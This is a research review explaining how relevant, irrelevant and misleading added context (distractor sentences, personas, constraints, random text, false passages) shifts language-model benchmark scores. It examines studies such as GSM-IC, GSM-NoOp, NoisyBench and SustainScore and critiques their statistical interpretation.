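# How relevant and irrelevant added context changes language-model benchmark scores

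## What it means for added context to be relevant

Researchers compare language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, by testing them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The reported score is usually accuracy, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. The text a model receives, called the prompt, rarely contains only the question. A developer's instructions, a worked example, or a document found by a search engine may come before it. Added context is any text in the prompt other than the test question.

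Added context changes scores, and whether a change counts against the model depends on what was added. A good hint is expected to raise accuracy. A drop in accuracy after an irrelevant sentence, such as one about somebody's shoe size, is harder to excuse because the question is no more difficult than before.

### How a score comes about

An example of a primary-school arithmetic question is "Mara buys 4 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 5; how many are left?" The answer is 4 × 6 − 5 = 19.

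An evaluator needs a protocol to test a model on this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), lists the decisions involved in writing one: which questions to include, how to format the prompt, how to query the model and how to score its responses.

The harness is the software and prompts used to run a model on a test or in a product. It wraps the question in a prompt, which often begins with a system prompt, the instructions that a developer or operator places before the user's message. The model then writes its response in small pieces called tokens, choosing each partly at random, so the same prompt can produce the answer 19 on one run and 21 on the next. NAAIMES notes that setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not remove all of the variation,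 and recommends running several trials per question. Next, an extractor, often a short pattern-matching rule, picks the final answer out of the response, and a grader compares it with the reference answer. When a simple comparison isn't enough, the grader may be a second language model, and people should check its verdicts against human ones.

Every stage of an evaluation can change the score even when the model stays the same. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the small open model Qwen3-8B once on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems much like Mara's, and scored the stored responses with three extraction rules. The model scored 90.37% when the rule took the last number in the response and 87.87% when it took the number after a fixed marker. A looser rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up intermediate arithmetic,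 much as it might take 24 instead of 19 in Mara's problem. Raising the limit on response length from 8 tokens to 1,024 raised the score from 0.08% to 93.18%.

An answer that the extractor cannot find usually counts as wrong. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), extraction at first failed on 97.99% of the small model Gemma-3-4B-It's Korean responses, compared with 13.33% of its English ones. After the researchers improved the procedure, the failure rate fell below 15% for every model they tested. The developers of the LFM2 models built their own harness for a similar reason. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), stricter public parsers may miss correct answers that come in an unexpected format.

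In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft guide to benchmark evaluation for comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

So a score belongs to a model, a set of questions and a context together, under a fixed way of sampling, extracting and grading. Write A(m, Q, c) for the accuracy of model m on questions Q with added context c, and ∅ for no added context. The score shift is then

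score shift = A(m, Q, c) − A(m, Q, ∅),

in percentage points. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, use the same difference to measure personas, short descriptions of who the model is supposed to be, against an empty persona.

The difference can also be calculated for a single question. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) treat correctness as a probability. If s₀ is the probability that a model answers a question correctly with no added context, and s₁ to s_M are its probabilities under M different contexts, the change for that question is the average of s₁ to s_M, minus s₀. These probabilities can't be observed directly, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them by asking each question 20 times without context and twice under each of ten contexts. If a model solves the pen question in 18 of 20 tries without an added text and 15 of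 20 with it, the estimated change is −15 percentage points, some or all of which may be luck.

The baseline ∅, a run "without added context", often already contains instructions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which worked with 56 benchmarks, used its own system prompts to constrain multiple-choice and short answers wherever the original paper had not supplied one. In practice, ∅ means the harness's ordinary prompt, and the score shift measures the effect of adding to that prompt.

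### Relevance of use and relevance of topic

*Refocusing on Relevance* (2021) quotes a definition by Hjørland and Christensen under which a thing is relevant to a task if it makes reaching the task's goal more likely. This nearly works here, but it doesn't specify who must become more likely to reach the goal. If it is the model under test, the definition is circular. Text that raised the score would be relevant because it raised the score, and no model could ever fail to use relevant text.

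The relevance of added text should be judged by reference to a competent solver, not the model. Relevant context is added text that a competent solver could use to get the task right more often. Irrelevant context is added text that should change neither the correct answer nor the way to reach it. A competent solver here is able and careful, but fallible and ignorant of some things, because if the solver were perfect, no added text could help and none would count as relevant.

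Under these definitions, relevant text should raise accuracy or leave it unchanged, and irrelevant text should not affect it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues set the same two standards for personas: a persona with the right expertise should do no worse than no persona, and a persona with an irrelevant attribute should change nothing. Text that changes the correct answer fits neither definition because it creates a new question. For example, adding "then she gives away 2 more" makes the answer 17.

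People often use "relevant" more loosely, to mean about the same subject. *An Iterative Utility Judgment Framework Inspired by Philosophical Relevance via LLMs* (2024), a paper on document search, treats usefulness as a higher standard, because a passage can be on topic and still not help answer the question. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) studies systems that fetch documents and put them in the model's prompt. It found a small positive correlation between how relevant the documents were and how much they helped the model, with a number of cases in which highly relevant documents went with poor answers.

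Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) distinguished topic from relevance in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, one of the first distraction experiments. To a problem about fairground tickets, they added a sentence on either a related topic (how many kilometers someone rides to the bus station) or a different one (someone's shoe size). The researchers checked by hand that the added sentences did not change the standard solution, so both kinds are irrelevant.

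### Information and instructions

Added text can state a fact, such as "each box weighs 3 kilograms", or give an instruction, such as "write dates year first". A solver can safely ignore a fact that has no bearing on the question. An instruction is harder to dismiss, because someone with authority over the conversation wanted it there, and a product that skipped its operator's rules whenever they seemed irrelevant would not be very useful.

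Developers write this duty down in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec, and one clause in the test set requires the assistant to strive to follow all applicable system, developer and user instructions, except where one conflicts with an instruction of higher authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this order of authority the Chain of Command.

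The word "applicable" matters here because the rule about dates applies only to dates, and the pen question has none. The right reply is just 19, and opening with today's date to comply would be a misreading of the rule. The Model Spec of October 2026 is broadly consistent with this reading. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand human intentions and values, beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive.

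Where a sentence appears in the prompt can determine whether it is an instruction or information. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a rule from OpenAI's first Model Spec that instructions inside quoted text, attached files or tool outputs count as information by default. For example, the model should follow "Write dates year first" when it appears in the system prompt, but treat it as a fact about the style guide when it appears in a pasted one.

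An irrelevant instruction is therefore a somewhat different test from an irrelevant fact. The solver should ideally ignore the fact, but has to work out whether the instruction applies, follow it where it does, and still get the arithmetic right.

### The pen question under six additions

The correct answer is 19 in every row below.

| Added text | Kind | What an ideal solver does |
|---|---|---|
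| "Four boxes of 6 make 24 pens." | Useful hint | Checks it, then subtracts 5 |
| "Answer with a number." | Self-evident constraint | Answers as before |
| "Each box weighs 3 kilograms." | Related distractor | Leaves the weight out |
| "Write dates year first." | Unrelated instruction | Finds no date and changes nothing |
| The hint, the weight and the date rule together | Mixture | Uses the hint, drops the weight, keeps the date rule in reserve |
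| "vorib qetul xamp drosk" | Random characters | Ignores them |

The hint is relevant because it supplies one step of the solution. The ideal solver still checks it, since a hint can be wrong. "Four boxes of 6 make 26 pens" would leave the correct answer at 19, but it bears directly on the solution. A model that accepted it would be misled, which is a different failure from being distracted.

The term "self-evident constraint" comes from Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. It means an added requirement that the model's own correct answer already met before anyone stated it. Qi and colleagues first let a model solve a task, then read constraints off the successful response. Scripts extracted constraints on length and keywords, and a language model described the response's method, style and structure. When the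 researchers checked 200 of the resulting constraints by hand, 195 matched the response they came from. They then put the task to the model again with five constraints attached, one of each type, and computed

SustainScore = tasks still solved with the constraints ÷ tasks solved without them.

Unlike the score shift, this measure counts only questions that the model got right at first, so it can record losses but never gains.

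Whether a constraint is self-evident depends on the response it came from. Suppose a model wrote "4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 5 = 19, so 19 pens are left". That response already meets the constraint "answer with a number", but "answer with only a number" would rule out the working. A self-evident constraint can still be relevant. For example, one of Qi and colleagues' method constraints tells the model to use a system of linear equations in two variables, which would be a hint to a solver who had not yet found a method.

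A related distractor is irrelevant text that resembles the task in topic, wording or form. The detail about the boxes' weight does so in all three ways, because it mentions the boxes, gives a number, and looks like something a word problem would include for a reason.

Random characters are the least relevant kind of added context. Zhang and colleagues made pseudo-words of 3 to 8 random lowercase letters, filtered out strings that are common in English, and placed about 10,000 tokens of them between the system message and the question. They do not claim that such text is natural. It contains no information to use or instructions to follow, so it is the cleanest way to test whether the mere presence of extra text changes answers.

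### Hard cases

Luz de Araujo and colleagues class the persona "Your name is Gustavo" as irrelevant to mathematics, and it cannot help anyone subtract. They count "uneducated person" and "expert in history" as relevant, reasoning that a model playing such a role should perform accordingly. Under relevance by use, both descriptions are irrelevant, since neither would help a competent solver reach 19. The two classifications differ because a persona is partly an instruction to play someone, and it is not obvious that a model playing an uneducated person ought to get the answer right. A lower score under that persona is therefore weak evidence of distraction, much weaker than a lower score under a name.

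An instruction such as "Reply in under 50 words" may be important to someone reading on a phone, but it is irrelevant to correctness as long as it leaves room for the solution. A grader that checks only the numerical answer doesn't measure whether the model complied. Verma found that Qwen3-8B used about 290 tokens on an average GSM8K problem when it had enough room, so a strict limit would cut into the working and change how the model reaches the answer. This can seriously handicap a model that reasons in its reply, while the same limit can be irrelevant for a model that reasons in a separate block first.

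The reminder "Remember that Mara gives some pens away" is true but only repeats the question. A fallible solver might otherwise forget the last step, so the reminder passes the test for relevance, though only barely. Relevance makes a gain possible but doesn't guarantee one. A strong model should gain almost nothing from this reminder, so an unchanged score would not indicate a fault in the model.

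The content of a worked translation exercise is irrelevant to an arithmetic problem about pens. But if the exercise ends with "The answer is" followed by the answer, it shows the model a format that the answer extractor can read, so the score may rise even though the model's arithmetic is no better. The order of examples can also affect scores, even when their content stays the same. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders before 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

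### Two senses of "mixed"

Context is mixed when some of the added text is relevant and some is irrelevant. The two kinds of text may be in separate items, such as one document with the hint about 24 pens and another with the weight of the boxes. They may also be in the same item, typically a skill file, which is a document of reusable instructions that an agent (a language model that works in several steps and can use tools) loads for a particular kind of task. A skill file on stock-keeping might contain one useful line about counting what remains after goods go out and two pages on how to lay out an invoice.

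An evaluator can remove separate items one at a time to measure what each contributes. Removing the skill file takes out the useful line along with the rest, so the score shift is a net figure, and a shift of zero could mean that the file did nothing or that help and harm cancelled out. But *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* found a complication with separate items. As the number of documents grew, the average benefit kept rising while the correlation between relevance and benefit fell. The paper tentatively attributes this to the non-relevant documents in larger sets.

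Whether an added item is relevant can also depend on what else has been added. Shi and colleagues tried telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information in the question. The pen question alone contains nothing to ignore, but once the weight of the boxes is added, the instruction becomes good advice that a competent solver could use.

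## Irrelevant facts in the question or its documents

The simplest way to test a model with irrelevant context is to add an unnecessary fact to an otherwise unchanged question. Most of the early experiments did this with grade-school arithmetic, where it is easy to check that the correct answer stays the same, and they found large drops in scores. Those results are now dated because newer models have replaced the ones tested, and some of the tests measured more than distraction.

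### One added sentence, 2023

Shi and colleagues built their test, GSM-IC, from 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of the prompting methods they studied had already solved. They used templates to add one sentence to each problem, and varied that sentence in three ways. It was either on the problem's topic or off it. It mentioned either someone connected with the problem ("Jeanne's neighbor") or a stranger ("Ada"). The number in it was either within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or well outside that range. They generated 58,052 questions this way and used 4,000 of them in their experiments.

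The main model, code-davinci-002 from OpenAI's Codex series, was given one worked example that showed its steps (chain-of-thought prompting). Its accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% on the altered ones. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 fell from 80.0% to 68.4%. A stricter measure counted a problem as solved only if the model got every tested version of it right, and there were about 40 versions of each problem. By that measure, code-davinci-002 scored 6.0%, so its errors were spread over nearly all the problems rather than concentrated in a few hard ones.

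The topic of the added sentence affected scores the most. Code-davinci-002 scored 63.1% with on-topic sentences and 80.7% with off-topic ones. The gap was smaller for names (68.3% with a connected person, 76.6% with a stranger) and smallest for the size of the number (70.2% and 74.6%).

In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, and the model must calculate what Maria will spend on soap in a year. The answer is $48. The added sentence says that Maria's neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. When prompted to break the problem into smaller questions, the model used the 10 months in its calculation and answered $960. With chain-of-thought prompting, it didn't use the 10 but ignored how long a bar lasts, and answered $96. An irrelevant sentence can therefore lead to a wrong answer even when the model doesn't use the number in it.

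Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the majority answer from 20 attempts did more, raising it to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 attempts was correct for 99.7% of the altered problems, so the model could solve nearly all of them, but not reliably.

The 95.0% baseline is high partly because GSM-IC uses problems that some method had already solved. The same prompt scored only 60.3% on a broader set of GSM8K problems. If the model had solved some of the 100 problems by luck, any rewording would have made it miss a few, even without a distractor. GSM-IC has no reworded version without a distractor to measure this effect, so the 22.6-point drop probably overestimates the harm from irrelevant information.

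### A clause that looks as if it matters, 2024

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used distractors that were harder to dismiss. The researchers, mostly at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. For a version called GSM-NoOp, they added clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

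| Model | Without the clause | With the clause | Score shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | −15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | −28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | −31.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | −58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | −62.7 |

The paper's headline drop of up to 65% appears to compare Phi-3-mini's 18.0% with its 83.7% on the original GSM8K. The table uses the templated questions without the clause as the baseline, which is fairer because the names and numbers change in both columns.

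Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved examples, each with a useless clause that the solution correctly left out. The examples did not improve Llama 3 8B's score, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. In GSM-IC, however, a single example of this kind had raised code-davinci-002 from 72.4% to 76.8%. The difference may come from the distractors, since a clause about the kiwis being counted is harder to ignore than one about a neighbor's bus ride.

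### Four kinds of addition

*Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025) tested 13 models, most from 2024, on GSM8K problems with four kinds of added text. In one problem, Claire makes a 3-egg omelet every morning, and the model must work out how many dozens of eggs she eats in four weeks.

| Name in the paper | What the researchers added | Average change (points) |
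|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles, up to 90% of what the model can take in | −55.9 |
| Pathological | An unusual instruction, such as to put a color before every adjective | −8.5 |
| Relevant context | Background details, such as Claire's being a fitness enthusiast | −7.0 |
| Combo | The background details and the unusual instruction together | −12.9 |

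The paper calls these figures percentage differences, but they appear to be percentage points, because each experiment used 56 questions and almost every figure for a single model is a multiple of 1/56.

People are most likely to quote the first row, but it needs the most careful interpretation. The prompt falsely introduced the documents as context that the model "may find useful". In about 30% of these runs the model gave no answer, often because it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Llama 3.1 8B never answered, and its 75.0-point drop is included in the average. Such failures may be due to the prompt's length rather than its content. The average also covers only ten models, because limits on Anthropic's service prevented its three models from being included. Of the ten, GPT-4o lost 62.5 points and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview lost 3.6, or two questions.

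The paper's "relevant context" is what this report calls a related distractor, since Claire's fitness has no bearing on the eggs. Each model also wrote its own background details, so a weak model could have garbled the question before trying to answer it. This may partly explain why Llama 3.2 3B lost 19.6 points while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B lost nothing.

The unusual instructions had little effect on the strongest models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored no lower with them, and o1-preview got one fewer question right. Mixtral 8x22B's score fell by 21.4 points. With 56 questions and, in most cases, one run of each, a change of a question or two could easily be chance. Combining the instruction with the background details lowered scores more than either did alone, but by less than the sum of the two separate drops, 15.5 points.

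Some of the irrelevant additions helped. One model answered 11 to a problem about miles walked, but when Chatziveroglou and colleagues told it to end every sentence with an exclamation mark, it wrote out its steps and got the correct answer, 13. The instruction changed the form of the reply, and replies that showed the steps were more likely to be correct.

### Controlling the amount

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a benchmark in which the experimenter sets the number of distractors. Varying that number shows how harm grows with the amount of irrelevant text, which adding one sentence or a whole library doesn't. A program lays out a problem as a network of quantities, each calculated from others, and marks the path that leads to the answer. It then attaches extra quantities off that path and turns everything into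 sentences of the same form, so a distractor looks just like a fact the solver needs. For example, if the question is about the markets on one campus, a distractor may give the number of markets on another.

The researchers tested six models on problems of two to five steps with 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Step accuracy is a strict measure because it requires every equation in the working to be correct and to use only quantities the model has already defined. Final-answer accuracy fell much less, so an ordinary benchmark, which grades only the answer, would have shown a smaller decline. GSM-DC does its arithmetic modulo 5, so there are only five possible answers and faulty working will sometimes produce the right one.

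Yang and colleagues report that distractors do more harm in longer problems. They fit the error rate E to the number of distractors m with a power law,

E ∝ m^δ,

where a larger δ means that errors grow faster. For Grok-3-Beta, δ rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. The second value can't hold over the whole range if E is the error in step accuracy. It would make the error almost four times as large at fifteen distractors as at one, and Grok's error already starts at 57%. The endpoints, 57% and 81%, imply a δ of about 0.13. The formula is therefore a poor guide to actual scores, whatever one makes of the general trend. Chatziveroglou and colleagues found that the number of steps made little difference, but their 56 questions were spread over every length of problem, which leaves very few at each.

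Training can remove much of this weakness, at least in a small model. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on problems without distractors and got a step accuracy of 82.0% on clean problems of up to 15 steps, but only 35.9% when the problems contained distractors. After training on problems with many distractors, the same model scored 82.3% on clean problems and 78.0% on problems with distractors.

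Adding distractors also lengthens the prompt, and GSM-DC doesn't separate the two effects. Adapala (2025) tried to separate them in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, using 200 multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several passages. Adapala mixed irrelevant passages into the relevant ones until the irrelevant passages made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the text. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85% with no irrelevant text, and 82%, 78% and 72% as the irrelevant share rose. It scored 82% in a length-matched control, which padded the relevant passages with neutral sentences from old literature.

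Irrelevant documents lowered the score by ten points more than the same amount of harmless padding. Both are irrelevant text, but the documents probably looked more like the evidence the model was searching for. The ten-point difference is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the 72% and the 82% overlap and only Gemini had usable results. Three of the other four models scored 0% even with nothing added, and GPT-4o often left out its final answer.

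### Irrelevant text compared with false text

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (June 2026) reported a larger comparison in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. They mainly study groups of models that debate each other, but they first tested single models with one added passage. Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, all with publicly available weights, answered 1,142 questions on common sense, moral judgment and multi-step factual knowledge. The prompt presented the passage as extra information, with no warning that it might be wrong.

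| Added passage | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Relevant and true: supports the correct answer | Rose |
| Relevant and false: supports a wrong answer | Fell by 12 to 43 points |
| Irrelevant and true: from Wikipedia | Moved by at most 6 points |
| Irrelevant and false: written to mislead on another question | Moved by at most 6 points, with one exception |
| Filler without content, as long as the average false passage | Moved by at most 6 points |

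The exception was GLM-4.7-Flash, which lost 19 points on moral judgments when given a false passage meant for a different question. Every question in that set asks whether something is ethical or unethical, so an argument about one case may have affected the model's answer about another, though Becker and colleagues do not test this.

Like the wrong hint about 26 pens, the relevant false passages mislead the model instead of distracting it. A study that mixes false claims into its irrelevant text will therefore report a much larger drop in scores than irrelevant text alone would cause.

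### Why related distractors usually do more harm

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared related and unrelated text on a broader set of tasks. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, adds a random document, a random chat history, or a hard negative to 11 existing datasets. A hard negative is a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. They tested seven reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The newest were from 2025.

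| Test | Model | Nothing added | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (multi-hop questions) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3% | 85.0% | 37.4% |
| BBEH-Mini (varied reasoning puzzles) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.2% | 66.3% | 35.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
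| MultihopRAG (questions over several documents) | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.0% | 41.0% | 63.3% |

The first two rows show the usual pattern, in which a random document barely affects the model's score and a hard negative cuts it by half or more. The last two rows show the reverse. Documents that resemble the question are more likely to lower the score, but the effect varies by model and task.

The drop of up to 80% that Lee and colleagues report is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model, and depends on their use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. This model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The ordinary average of its 11 scores still falls heavily, from 48.5% to 26.8%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ordinary average falls by about 6 points with random documents and 23 with hard negatives. Lee and colleagues also attribute Gemini's fall from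 94.0% to 60.5% on BBQ, a test of social bias, to random text, but their results list the 60.5% under hard negatives. With a random document, Gemini scored 90.0%.

Some of the hard negatives may have misled the models more than they distracted them. The researchers filtered out passages that helped with the answer, but that filter would not have removed passages that confidently supported a wrong one. Becker and colleagues found that such passages hurt performance far more than irrelevant ones do. It would be a mistake to attribute all of Gemini's 50-point drop on MuSiQue to irrelevance.

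One reason to expect related distractors to lower accuracy more than unrelated ones is that they take more work to rule out. A solver can dismiss a shoe size at a glance, but has to think about whether five small kiwis should be counted. Lee and colleagues found that models wrote out more reasoning and were less accurate when the distractor was more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not produce longer responses, so the extra reasoning wasn't just a reaction to having more to read.

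The other reason is that related text contains plausible wrong answers. The clearest evidence comes from a document-search experiment in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023), which tested Llama 2 13B on five sets of questions, with and without passages from a search engine. Without a passage, the model correctly answered who plays Jason on the television series *General Hospital*. It got the question wrong when the prompt included a search result about an actor named Jason who was known for playing someone called Cooper.

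Yoran and colleagues examined errors like this by hand. In Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, they looked at questions the model answered correctly on their own but incorrectly with a passage added. The model's wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of cases when the passage was a low-ranked search result for the same question, and in 37% when it came from a search for a different question. A related passage tends to contain a name or date of the right type, which the model then gives as its answer.

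The 37% also means that most errors with random passages were not copied from them. Random passages lowered this model's scores by more than 10 points on average across the five sets. Related text causes errors in an additional way, beyond any effect it shares with unrelated text.

This matters for any product that looks things up, because search engines choose documents that resemble the question. When a search fails, it nearly always returns a related distractor. In the same study, even Google's top result lowered accuracy on two of the five question sets, both of which contain questions that don't spell out their reasoning steps. Training on a mixture of useful and useless passages largely fixed the problem, and 1,000 examples were enough. As with GSM-DC, the model could learn to ignore irrelevant text once its training included some.

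### Are some of the errors reasonable readings?

People who write school problems rarely include a number that isn't needed, and people who solve them know this. A pupil who reads an odd detail about small kiwis may therefore decide that the teacher wants it used. Shi and colleagues cite psychology studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems. On this view, a model that subtracts the small kiwis has correctly learned the convention that numbers in a problem are meant to be used, and its answer should not be marked wrong.

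The objection is fair for some questions. One GSM-NoOp problem is to find how much more 10 loaves of sourdough cost than 10 muffins if the buyers plan to give away 3 of the loaves and 2 of the muffins. The reference answer is $60, which ignores the donation. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. The word "if" ties the donation to the question, so a careful person might well leave those items out too, or ask what was meant.

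This explanation is much weaker for other problems. One asks what Liam should pay now for some school supplies, given that prices were 10% cheaper last year because of inflation. The question lists today's prices, which total $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90. No sensible reading of the question makes last year's total the price now. A convention about word problems also can't explain why off-topic sentences, such as the one about shoe size, lowered scores in GSM-IC, or why the working for Maria's soap reached $96 without using the extra number.

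Models probably made some of these errors, but not most, because they assumed that every detail must count, at least in models of that period. If that were the main cause, telling them otherwise should have fixed most of the errors. In GSM-IC, the instruction to ignore irrelevant information recovered 5.4 of the 22.6 points lost, about a quarter. In GSM-NoOp, eight examples in which useless clauses were ignored recovered nothing for the two models reported. This test is rough, and a better estimate would need people's scores on the same altered questions, which these studies don't provide.

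### Which drops have shrunk

Unrelated text lowers capable models' accuracy much less than it used to. In 2023, adding off-topic sentences lowered code-davinci-002's accuracy from 95.0% to about 81% on problems chosen for being solvable. In the 2026 comparison by Becker and colleagues, adding whole irrelevant passages changed accuracy by 6 points or less in all but one case. The tasks differ, so the comparison between the two results is rough. The problem still existed in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 12 points on GPQA Diamond after a random document was added.

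Comparisons within one study are cleaner, and they show the same pattern. On GSM-NoOp, o1-preview lost about half as many points as GPT-4o, which came out a few months earlier. When Chatziveroglou and colleagues filled the prompt with documents, GPT-4o lost 35 of 56 questions and o1-preview lost two.

Models show less sign of progress on related distractors, given how badly hard negatives hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro on multi-hop questions. But none of these studies tested the frontier models of 2026. The GSM-NoOp scores in particular come from 2024 models, so they don't show what current systems get wrong.

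## Single instructions that should not change the answer

Researchers have added short instructions to benchmark questions without changing the correct answers. For example, "Your favorite color is green" is irrelevant to a question about Mara's pens. So is "avoid the word 'metal'", although a model should obey it. Scores usually fell, sometimes sharply. But several of the most striking figures also reflect chance, extra tasks, or a grader that may have missed correct answers.

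### Names and favorite colors

In 2025, Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested personas on nine models with publicly available weights, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, all at temperature zero. The researchers set three standards for how personas should affect scores. An expert persona should do no worse than no persona (expertise advantage), an irrelevant attribute should change nothing (robustness), and a relevant attribute should move the score in the expected direction (fidelity). For example, fidelity requires a persona with a college education to beat one with only primary school.

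Expert personas met the expertise standard in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Fidelity was less consistent. The largest Llama and Gemma models ranked the education levels roughly as expected in 51% to 88% of tasks, while the smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly showed no clear order.

The robustness measure needs a formula. Let M(p, T) be the accuracy on task T with persona p, and M(∅, T) the accuracy with no persona. For a set I of irrelevant personas,

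robustness(I, T) = the minimum, over all p in I, of M(p, T) − M(∅, T).

The effect of an irrelevant persona is measured here as the score shift under the worst-performing of twelve names or six colors, and it should be zero. The share of tasks with a statistically significant effect ranged from 14% (Qwen2.5-3B with colors) to 59% (Llama 3.1 70B with colors and Llama 3.1 8B with names). The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Bigger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

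Taking the minimum exaggerates the harm, because the result would usually be negative even if names had no effect. Suppose the thirteen scores for a task (twelve names and the baseline) differ only by luck. On average, the baseline would be lowest in one task out of thirteen, and the measure would be negative in the other twelve because at least one name would score below the baseline. If luck gives each score a standard deviation of 1 point, the worst of twelve names will be about 1.6 points below the baseline on average, and the worst of six colors about 1.3 points.

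Counting only significant differences removes some of this bias, but testing the worst of twelve names still gives twelve chances of a false alarm. If each test has a 2.5% chance of falsely showing a negative effect, up to 26% of tasks will have at least one such false alarm for names, and up to 14% will for colors. Luz de Araujo and colleagues mention no correction for this. The 14% at the bottom of their range is therefore weak evidence of any effect, but the 59% is too high for false alarms alone to explain.

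The drop of almost 30 points is also too large to be luck, even on the smallest task, which has 200 questions. But it is the most extreme of 4,374 comparisons (nine models, 27 tasks and 18 irrelevant personas), so it is a poor guide to what usually happens when an operator names an assistant Gustavo. A regression across models and tasks is a better guide to the typical effect. In it, names and colors lowered scores significantly, which suggests that some of the harm is real and not just a result of picking the largest drop.

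The researchers also tried telling the models that attributes irrelevant to the task should not influence their answers. This and two related methods made the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models more robust. But across all the models, the methods increased the number of tasks on which irrelevant personas hurt performance.

### Constraints the model had already met

SustainScore, which Qi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, is the share of previously solved tasks that a model still solves when five self-evident constraints are added. The constraints come from the model's own correct answers, so they should be easy to satisfy.

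Qi and colleagues tested 21 models on 1,000 mathematics problems, 1,200 multi-hop questions and 319 programming tasks. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of previously solved tasks that each model still solved with an added instruction.

| Model | Mathematics | Multi-hop questions | Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
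| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5 | 73.0 | 86.6 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score of the 21 models, but it still made elementary mistakes. In one GSM8K problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The constraints required Claude to avoid the word "metal", write at least 18 sentences, use clear headings, and work out each person's crabs before adding them up. Claude correctly found 40, 36 and 46, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

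### How much of the loss is luck?

A score below 100% doesn't prove that the constraints did any harm. As with GSM-IC, the starting set includes tasks that the model solved only by luck. Take a model that always solves 50 of 100 questions and has an even chance on each of the other 50. It solves about 75 the first time. If it tries those 75 again with nothing added, it will solve the 50 certain ones and about half of the 25 lucky ones. Its SustainScore will be 62.5 ÷ 75, or 83%, without a single constraint. In general, if pᵢ is the chance of solving question i, the expected score with no real change is

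(sum of pᵢ²) ÷ (sum of pᵢ).

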